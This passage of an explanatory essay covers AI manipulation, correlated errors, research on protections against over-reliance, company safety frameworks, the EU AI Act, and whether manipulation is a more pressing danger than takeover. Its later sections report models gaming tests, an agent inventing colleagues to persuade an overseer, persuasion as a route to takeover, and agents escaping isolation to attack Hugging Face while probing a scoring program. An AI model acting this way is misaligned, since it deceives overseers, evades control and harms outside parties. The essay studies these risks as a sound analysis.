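All the errors described so far in this section were unintended, though some people later hid them. If someone slanted a system's output on purpose, institutions that trusted it would make slanted decisions, and the effect would grow with the number of institutions using the same system. The discussion of AI below is inference, because there seems to be no publicly documented case of a provider deliberately slanting a language model that many public offices relied on.

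Suppose 100 offices each make the wrong decision in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, someone whom one office wrongly rejects can apply to another, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If every office uses the same system and follows its answer, the second office repeats the first one's mistake, and the chance stays at 5%. The average error rate is the same in both situations, but a second opinion no longer helps. Statisticians call such errors correlated.

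Ordinary faults can be correlated too, as Horizon's were. But whoever controls a system can choose where it errs, as with the one slanted answer to the pension saver. If the slant affected only answers about one supplier, one medicine or one group of applicants, an audit of general accuracy would probably miss it. Officials who compared their conclusions would see that they agreed, and might well take this as confirmation.

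One documented case involves older software, an electronic records system that the company Practice Fusion supplied to many doctors' offices. Practice Fusion took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and let it help design an alert that appeared while doctors were treating patients with pain. The doctors took the alert for impartial clinical guidance, but its purpose was to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's products. In 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

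Airlines did something similar earlier and more openly. In the early 1980s, most American travel agents used booking systems owned by American Airlines or United. These systems listed their owner's flights ahead of better connections on other airlines. Agents tended to book from the first screen, so a small change in the order of flights shifted many bookings. US regulators banned the practice in 1984.

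These cases show that owners and sponsors have used a shared system to influence many offices at once, and that slanting its output can be profitable. A language model would give them more scope to do this, because it can write reasons for the preferred choice that fit each case, whereas an alert or a list looks the same to everyone. But a precise slant would be harder to maintain, because offices ask language models many different questions and often get slightly different answers to the same one.

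Using models from several companies would help less than one might expect, because different companies' models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, though the companies had not coordinated this. A slant that one company secretly builds into its model need not appear in another's, so a second model is a better safeguard against one dishonest provider than against mistakes that models share.

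## What protects people, and how well does it work?

Comparing models from different companies is one possible protection against wrong or slanted output. Users can also try to think before they accept an answer, employers can require a second check, developers can change how their models behave, and governments can ban some practices. Researchers have tested the protections for individual users most thoroughly and found mostly modest benefits.

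### Deciding before seeing the answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and was right three times out of four.

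In one forcing design, people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of which added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

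| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid less than half the damage that wrong suggestions caused. They also left the overall score almost unchanged, which implies that people rejected some good suggestions too. A calculation from the table's figures puts people's accuracy with these designs at roughly 67% on the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately.

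The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a short wait. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with the forcing designs and 30% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not find the task harder. A bigger obstacle is that the people who most liked and trusted a design tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses features by customer satisfaction may therefore drop the ones that protect people. On the full task, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly gained from the forcing designs.

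People often switch to a worse answer even after committing to their own. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. When ordinary advice on a logic question contradicted their first answer, people switched to it 56% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they would have done without that step.

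Asking people questions about an AI's work has not clearly helped. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The group asked about assumptions did significantly better only than the group asked "what if" questions, not than the group asked no questions, although according to the abstract the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. After adjustment for differences between participants, people asked about assumptions were less likely than those asked no questions to judge the AI's work accurately.

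A user can still make a decision before consulting a chatbot, with almost no effort. If the pension saver first writes down what she would do and why, she can later see which of her reasons the chatbot answered and which it only made her forget. The experiments give her some reason to do this, but not to rely on it alone.

### Displays of uncertainty and warnings

Language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). An obvious remedy is to show the uncertainty on the screen. Bo and colleagues did this for one group by highlighting in red the words the model had given a low probability. A second group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", and a third saw only the model's reasoning, without the final answer. These are the results for logic questions on which the advice contradicted the person's first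 answer.

| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, but also 14 points less likely to follow correct advice, though the 14-point drop could be due to chance. If both effects are real, highlighting helps only when at least 44% of the advice that people disagree with is wrong (14 ÷ 32). A good chatbot may well be wrong less often than that, and its users would then lose more from ignoring correct advice than they gained from rejecting mistakes.

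The plain disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice more than bad, and it took them hardly any extra time. With the final answer removed, people in the bean task spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. Each of the three additions made them rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate.

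The disclaimer's success was limited. It did not significantly improve people's use of advice in the bean task, and the whole session took only about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a message they see every day. Many chatbots already permanently display a line saying they can make mistakes, and regular users probably no longer read it.

A warning that appears only when something looks wrong might hold people's attention for longer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate language model detects manipulative patterns such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. The researchers tested it on 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. At several points the chatbot steered them towards a particular choice, such as a lower-rated,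 more expensive hotel.

People with no protection followed the steering 71.7% of the time, and people who received warnings they could dismiss followed it 53.7% of the time. People who had to reply in writing to each warning followed it 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Two other groups, which received a briefing on manipulative patterns beforehand instead of warnings, followed it about 60% of the time. With only 30 people per group, that drop from the unprotected group's rate could be chance. It is therefore too early to conclude that warnings work and briefings do not.

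The warnings did not make people better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The warnings may have just made them warier of whatever the chatbot suggested next. If so, the warnings would also discourage people from taking good advice, an effect the experiment did not measure.

False alarms are likely to be a serious problem outside the laboratory. In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector caught about 87% of the scripted manipulative messages but also flagged about 23% of the others. Ten of the 28 messages in the experiment were manipulative. If only one in 100 were, then 10,000 messages would produce about 87 correct warnings and more than 2,200 false ones. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct, since human reviewers found manipulation in 2% of the messages meant to be neutral.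 Even so, false alarms this frequent would soon annoy users.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also point out that such a monitor adds a second layer of persuasion and has to read every conversation. A company with a hidden interest could use it to steer people or find out who is easiest to steer. They therefore want independent audits of the monitor and a version that runs on the user's device.

### Labels and training

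Many proposals for regulating AI would require labels on AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on messages about public policy. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The shift did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI, messages labeled as written by a human and messages with no label, even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

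Earlier evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI. In another experiment, people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. These findings may be compatible, because people can say they find an AI's argument less convincing and still change their minds just as much. A label is therefore useful for informing people, but there is little reason to expect it to protect them.

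Early evidence is discouraging for labels that tell people why advice may be slanted, even though these should be more useful than labels that only say the advice came from a machine. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. In another experiment they cite, people who correctly recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product.

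Training has a similar weakness. Psychologists have tried "prebunking", which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so they will recognise the real thing. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that it helps people tell reliable information from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. In five studies of emotional manipulation, however, prebunking helped people recognise the tactic, but it helped them judge what was true only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this research used social media posts and other fixed material, not conversations. Training also did not stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in Pakistan.

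Experience with consequences seems to work better. Bonuses and immediate feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers. An employer could imitate this by occasionally testing staff with known errors and telling them immediately which ones they missed.

### A second channel and a second person

All the protections described so far depend on a person judging what is on the screen. A safer protection against impersonation is one that doesn't need that judgement. Someone who receives an unexpected request for money can end the call and ring the supposed sender on a number taken from an old contract or the back of a bank card. The fraudster probably doesn't control that second channel, so it doesn't matter how good the imitation was. A number supplied in the suspicious message is useless because it leads back to the fraudster.

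A question that only the real person could answer serves the same purpose. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

No controlled trial seems to have measured how much verification calls reduce fraud. The case for them rests on how impersonation works and on fraudsters' efforts to prevent them with false deadlines and demands for secrecy. A company can counter these tactics by requiring the call, however urgent or secret the request, and by forbidding managers to punish employees for making it. The call takes a few minutes and causes some awkwardness.

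The check works only if there is a real person or institution to call. The victim of a romance-baiting scam knows the supposed friend only through the fraudster's account, so she has no second channel. A bank that delays or refuses an unusual payment may be her last protection, as it was for the retired doctor in the study of older volunteers. A second channel helps against plain error or a hidden sponsor only if the person contacted knows the subject and has no stake in the answer.

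Many companies also require two people to approve a large payment. This makes theft by a single employee harder, but it protects against deception only if the second person confirms the request separately instead of relying on the first person's note. A second approver who had joined the Arup video call would have seen the same fake colleagues. Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same screen, made about as many errors as students working alone. The rule should apply to the total as well as to each payment, because a fraudster could avoid a per-payment limit by splitting the sum. The Arup employee sent the money in 15 transfers.

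### Can human review rescue a faulty system?

When an automated decision affects someone's benefits or freedom, the usual safeguard is a human reviewer. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that they can make matters worse. His argument runs as follows:

1. A government accepts that an algorithm is too risky to decide alone, but allows it on the condition that a person oversees it.
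2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policy expects of them, which is to notice when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but the permission stands, and a system that officials might otherwise have rejected now looks safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and reject that justification.

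Defenders of human review usually say that it fails when institutions do it badly, and that it works if reviewers have time, independent information and authority. The open-source maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code had all three, and no invented colleague could overrule him. Many official reviewers have none of these. A reviewer who has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and if the case file contains only the system's output, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

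These conditions help but do not guarantee success. Skitka's students had reliable gauges on the same screen and the authority to ignore the aid, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. In one experiment reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The authority to decide one case may also not be enough to correct the system, as the tribunal rulings on Robodebt showed.

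Green's argument about policies that merely require a "human in the loop" is stronger than the reply's, because such policies assume that reviewers can reliably catch errors, and experiments have repeatedly failed to find that ability. The reply is right that some reviewers do catch errors. An agency can test its own reviewers by inserting known mistakes into the material they review and counting how many they correct. If the reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the agency should not describe their approval as a safeguard.

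### What developers can change

Developers can protect many people at once without asking them to be vigilant. In Costello's experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, though it did not eliminate the effect. Limiting AI's speed and message length removed its advantage over coached debaters, but the same limits would make a chatbot slower and less informative for everyone who wanted help. Refusals stop some misuse. GPT-5.2, for example, argued against the conspiracy theories it was instructed to promote. People who run open models on their own computers don't have to use any of these measures, and operators with a hidden interest may choose not to.

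Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know whether it manipulates people. Developers can test this cheaply with a benchmark, in which another program scores the model's answers to a standard set of prompts. One benchmark, DarkBench, found manipulative patterns in about half of the conversations it tested across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog*. Such a test measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity). Akbulut and colleagues argue that it cannot measure how well those tactics work (efficacy), because a manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes a belief or decision, and simulated users may not react as people do. Their own experiments avoid this problem but take far more time and money.

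Even a careful test may make a model seem safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore manipulate less in a test than in ordinary conversations. Results also become outdated if the developer later changes the model or its instructions.

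### Two companies, two policies

AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on manipulation.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company would then have to review the case for the model's safety before releasing it. Google called the threshold exploratory and reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. That assessment used methods from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

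OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, the second of four levels. In April 2025 it removed the category and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These harms must also be measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

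OpenAI's position has some merit. Persuasion usually works gradually, its effects fade, and how much harm it does depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach. Investigators who watch real use may learn more about this than researchers who run experiments with paid volunteers. But investigators of misuse look for malicious users, and they are less suited to finding a model that has learned to flatter people or frighten them into staying, because no user has broken a rule. Testing before release can find such behavior while it is still easy to correct.

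In practice, the difference between Google's and OpenAI's frameworks is smaller than it looks. Google's threshold requires harm at a severe scale, so a chatbot that persuaded a few hundred people to give up their pensions would probably fall below it. Both companies leave most of the harms described so far to their ordinary rules, and both can change their frameworks whenever they like, as OpenAI did. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

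### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these protections mandatory. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act's provisions apply from different dates.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks | 2 August 2025 |
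| Article 50 | Requires disclosure of AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |

Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The prohibition applies if the system has this effect, even if nobody intended the harm.

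A chatbot that invents a midnight deadline and makes the pension saver lose her guaranteed income would probably meet every condition. If a secretly sponsored chatbot recommends a fund that happens to suit her, it does no significant harm and probably doesn't breach the ban. An honest mistake about the one-year rule falls outside the ban because it involves no manipulative technique. The companion apps that delay a goodbye are a harder case. Akbulut and colleagues observe that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, and the Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, but someone would still have to prove that the harm had become significant.

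Under Article 50, a company must make sure its chatbot tells people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content and disclosure of deepfakes, though the Omnibus gave providers of existing systems extra time to add the marks. The experiments on labels suggest that none of these rules will make AI much less persuasive. Fraudsters will ignore them, but they are still worth having because they forbid legitimate companies to sell AI companions that claim to be human.

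Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of this bias, and disregard or reverse the output. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules address part of Green's criticism, but Skitka's research with students showed that awareness is a weak remedy. The Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case or require evidence that overseers catch errors.

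The Act also leaves out some of the worst cases. An AI system that decides who receives public benefits counts as high-risk, so the Act would probably cover a model like the Dutch tax authority's from December 2027. It probably would not cover Horizon or Robodebt, even if Britain and Australia had the same law, because both applied fixed rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI excludes such software. For these systems, reforming the presumption that a computer was working matters more.

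Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google and OpenAI signed the code, so OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation in Europe a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check compliance and impose fines.

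## Is manipulation a more pressing danger than an AI takeover?

The EU's code of practice makes developers assess both harmful manipulation and loss of control, and ranks neither above the other. Several well-known writers rank manipulation higher, or seem to. They think people worry too much about machines seizing power, as in films, and too little about machines that mislead them. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will, has never happened, but misplaced trust in a computer has already helped send innocent people to prison.

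"More pressing" could mean that manipulation is more likely than a takeover, that it will happen sooner, or that it matters more. People often treat these as the same claim, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A burst pipe is more likely than a house fire, and most homeowners will have a burst pipe first, but that isn't a reason to put off buying a smoke alarm.

### Four versions of the case

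The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the case early, in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. He defines a hack as a clever use of a system its designers did not intend, and he counts the human mind among the systems that people can hack. His scenarios require no evil intent and no runaway superintelligence. He worries that AI can persuade people at computer speed and on a huge scale, for whoever pays for it, though he doesn't think being persuaded by an AI is worse in itself than being persuaded by a person. He set aside the general-purpose AI seen in films because he thought its practical applications were probably decades away.

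In his talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari went further. He thinks a machine can threaten humanity without a body or consciousness, because people run their banks, laws and religions through language. Films such as The Terminator assume that it must first be able to move around the physical world. A system that masters language could win people's affection, become their only source of information and surround them with illusions. It would not need killer robots, he says, because it could "get humans to pull the trigger". His essay for The Economist, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, also contrasts this danger with older fears of machines that kill or enslave people by physical means.

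The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing in The Atlantic in 2023, was most afraid of AI systems that pass for human online. In the passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called these counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw their creation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less alarmed, and in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without escaping human control. They regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

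These writers disagree about too much to count as one camp. Schneier worries mostly about powerful people using AI against everyone else. Harari fears what he calls an alien intelligence, and he warns that AI can produce more powerful AI and might get out of control. He therefore sees manipulation as another route to a takeover, not a reason to stop worrying about one. Dennett mainly objects to AI impersonating people, an objection that would not apply to a chatbot that openly says it is an AI and then gives slanted advice.

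Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger of takeover and part of the danger of manipulation. In 2023, Harari asked his audience to imagine what AI-written propaganda might do to the 2024 American election. In the title of a December 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that political misinformation "is not an AI Problem". They had examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not intended to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

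The remedy is also disputed. Harari wants governments to ban the release of powerful new AI tools until they are safe, and to require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. The economist Pierre Lemieux, in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people may fall for AI propaganda but thinks state control would make things worse, since a government could use the same machines against disobedient citizens.

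### Testing the premises

No single one of these writers makes the whole argument for giving manipulation priority, but it can be assembled from their work:

1. AI systems can already change what people believe and do.
2. They can do this without goals of their own and without acting independently.
3. People trust computers, which leaves them unguarded.
4. People have already suffered harm.
5. Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to preventing a takeover is lost to preventing manipulation.

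Experiments support the claim that AI can change people's minds, but outside experiments a persuader has to get people's attention, and the effects mostly fade. It is less clear whether AI is especially good at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not be meaningfully better at this than trained humans. They objected that in most tests, being persuaded costs participants nothing, or only a small donation of a kind people often make willingly. The later donation experiment, in which an AI outdid professional canvassers, doesn't refute their prediction, because giving a few pence to charity doesn't harm the donor. A better test would compare how often AI and experienced fraudsters succeed when they ask victims for their savings.

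Manipulation does not require a machine with goals of its own. A chatbot can cheat a pension saver simply by following the instructions of an operator who earns a commission. A takeover would require a system that seeks control, can get it, and can keep it when people resist. This is a good reason to think manipulation is more likely. But the harm from most manipulation will be limited, because the people behind it depend on a functioning society. A fraudster needs working banks, and an advertiser needs customers with money. A fanatic or a hostile government might have fewer reasons to limit the harm.

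Unexamined trust in computer output makes both manipulation and an AI takeover more dangerous, so it is no reason to put one ahead of the other. People do follow wrong output, at least until they see its errors beside the right answers. An engineer supervising an AI system who accepts its own report that it is behaving safely, without checking the logs, is making the same mistake as the students who followed the monitoring aid without looking at their gauges.

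The harm already observed is serious, but much of the recorded fraud might have happened without AI, and nobody built Horizon to mislead. These cases are evidence that trusting a machine can ruin lives, but weaker evidence about machines that manipulate.

Past harm is also a poor guide to events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. They add that governments still have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example.

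The first four premises are strong reasons to think that manipulation is more likely than a takeover and comes sooner. None of them is about how large either loss would be, so they cannot show that manipulation matters more.

### Why likelihood isn't enough

One way to compare a likely small loss with an unlikely large one is to multiply the chance of each by its size, which gives the expected loss. The numbers in this table are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

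| | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Takeover | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Takeover, with a lower chance | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Takeover, with a lower chance and a larger loss | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |

In the first two rows, manipulation is 90 times as likely as a takeover, but the expected loss from a takeover is about 11 times as large. With these losses, a takeover would be the greater concern if its chance exceeded 0.09% (0.9 ÷ 1,000).

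A sceptic can reply that both the 1% and the 1,000 are guesses. The third row changes one guess and reverses the ranking, and the fourth changes the other and reverses it back. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures because a forecaster has no past AI takeovers to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the chance, only personal judgement. They call presenting that judgement as a number "pseudo-quantification". One frequently cited figure comes from a survey of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. It is useful for a government to know what the researchers believe, but their estimate isn't a measured frequency like the share of houses that burn down each year.

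The sceptic's reply is right about the numbers, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible. A government that spends nothing on preventing a takeover is also guessing, because spending nothing makes sense only if a takeover is very unlikely or no spending would help. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to an editorial in Nature that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the bar should be for taking the risk seriously.

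Price's principle should apply only to catastrophes that there is some reason to think could happen. Otherwise, anyone could win a share of the budget by inventing a large enough one. For a takeover, that reason would have to come from how AI systems behave and how well people control them, so observing both carefully is more useful than arguing over whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

Even if everyone accepts the numbers, the ranking can change with the period they cover, because small recurring harms can add up to more than a rare disaster. If the 90% chance of losing 1 recurs every year, the expected loss over 20 years is 18, compared with 10 from a takeover that has a 1% chance of happening once in that time.

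The other consideration is how much good an effort would do. Suppose one programme could remove a tenth of the expected loss from one year's manipulation, saving 0.09, and another could, for the same money, remove a hundredth of the expected loss from a takeover, saving 0.10. The programmes would be almost equally worthwhile, although one danger is 11 times as large as the other. Someone could therefore believe that a takeover would be far worse and still sensibly spend money on fraud, where it's easier to tell what works.

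Timing also complicates the comparison. A town that floods a little every spring should deal with that first, unless it also needs a barrier against a much larger flood and the barrier takes fifteen years to build. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are "insufficiently immediate". It also objects to grouping risks together as speculative and then giving the whole group low priority. The two sides disagree partly about how quickly AI will improve, and they would disagree much less if both expected slow progress.

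### Persuasion as a route to takeover

All of this assumes two separate dangers. Some researchers think they overlap, because an AI that sought control might get it by persuading people.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, considered whether there could be an AI takeover without general intelligence or agency. He suggested that people using AI to spread their ideologies might damage public reasoning so badly that society lost its chance to prevent an AI catastrophe, possibly before any system could seize power itself. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, considered similar scenarios in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She was unsure whether persuasion was best seen as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, or part of how the world would change in the coming decades.

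Hackenburg and colleagues raise a narrower version of this concern in the introduction to their persuasion experiments. A system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. The experiments did not test this. The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, while an auditor has records to consult and a professional reason to be suspicious.

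Even so, voters have some protection because a political chatbot has to compete for their attention, whereas auditors are paid to read what the system produces. The system would also need to persuade only a few people, perhaps just one with the authority to give it a password or leave it running.

The danger depends heavily on how an organisation divides that authority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 5% chance of persuading each employee, and that they decide independently. If any of 20 employees can grant it access, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If three particular employees must all agree, the chance is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The second figure would rise sharply if the three discussed the request in a meeting where the system could address them all at once, or if two of them relied on the third's opinion.

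The nearest real case is the agent in AISI's exercise that invented colleagues. It tried to persuade someone with the authority to refuse it, as a system seeking control might, but its only aim was to solve the exercise.

The two dangers are still partly separate. Of the four sources of harm, the system's own conduct is the most closely connected to a takeover, because a system that deceives people to reach its goals is already behaving in a way that a takeover would require. A malicious user, an operator with a hidden interest and a plain error can each do great harm without making any AI system more independent. The remedies therefore differ. A law can require companies to disclose commissions that their chatbots conceal from savers, and an agent that might break out of a test can be isolated from the internet, but neither measure addresses the other problem.

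Manipulation by AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by making other disasters worse, even if AI never took control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing kinds of AI could increase the danger from known sources of existential risk. For example, a government might fail to contain a pandemic because AI had led much of the public to believe false claims about it.

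### Losing control by degrees

Takeover scenarios usually include a moment when people lose control to AI. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust build up and make each other worse. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse. On this view, work to reduce manipulation also addresses existential risk.

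*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence without any collapse and without any AI plotting against them. The argument has these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it can't ignore them entirely.
2. As AI takes over this work, institutions depend less on human participation and have less reason to serve human interests.
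3. Competition makes it costly to hold back. A firm or a country that insists on using slower human workers may lose to one that doesn't.
4. The losses reinforce each other. People with less economic power have less political influence, and so find it harder to pass laws that would protect either.

Misplaced trust would make the second step easier. Staff who have lost the skill to check a system may still have the legal authority to overrule it, but not the knowledge to use that authority well.

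Whether this gradual decline counts as a takeover is debatable, since people might freely agree to each step and object only to the result. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any bad news about AI could pass for a sign of decline, whereas a decisive takeover would be obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and keep control of important decisions, which would give people time to notice problems and reverse course. The Robodebt and Horizon errors lasted for years despite complaints, but people eventually corrected them through courts, journalism and inquiries that they still controlled.

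Researchers partly choose where manipulation ends and takeover begins. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys schemes for classifying these risks, including Kasirzadeh's pair of categories, and finds that the way researchers classify them seems fairly subjective. People who disagree about which danger deserves priority may therefore be classifying the same harm differently.

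### Is "science fiction" still a fair description?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

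The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

This shows that AI agents can get around their isolation, cooperate in large numbers and harm an outside company without anyone telling them to, and that their developer may not notice in time to stop them. A takeover would require these things, and dismissing them as science fiction is no longer reasonable.

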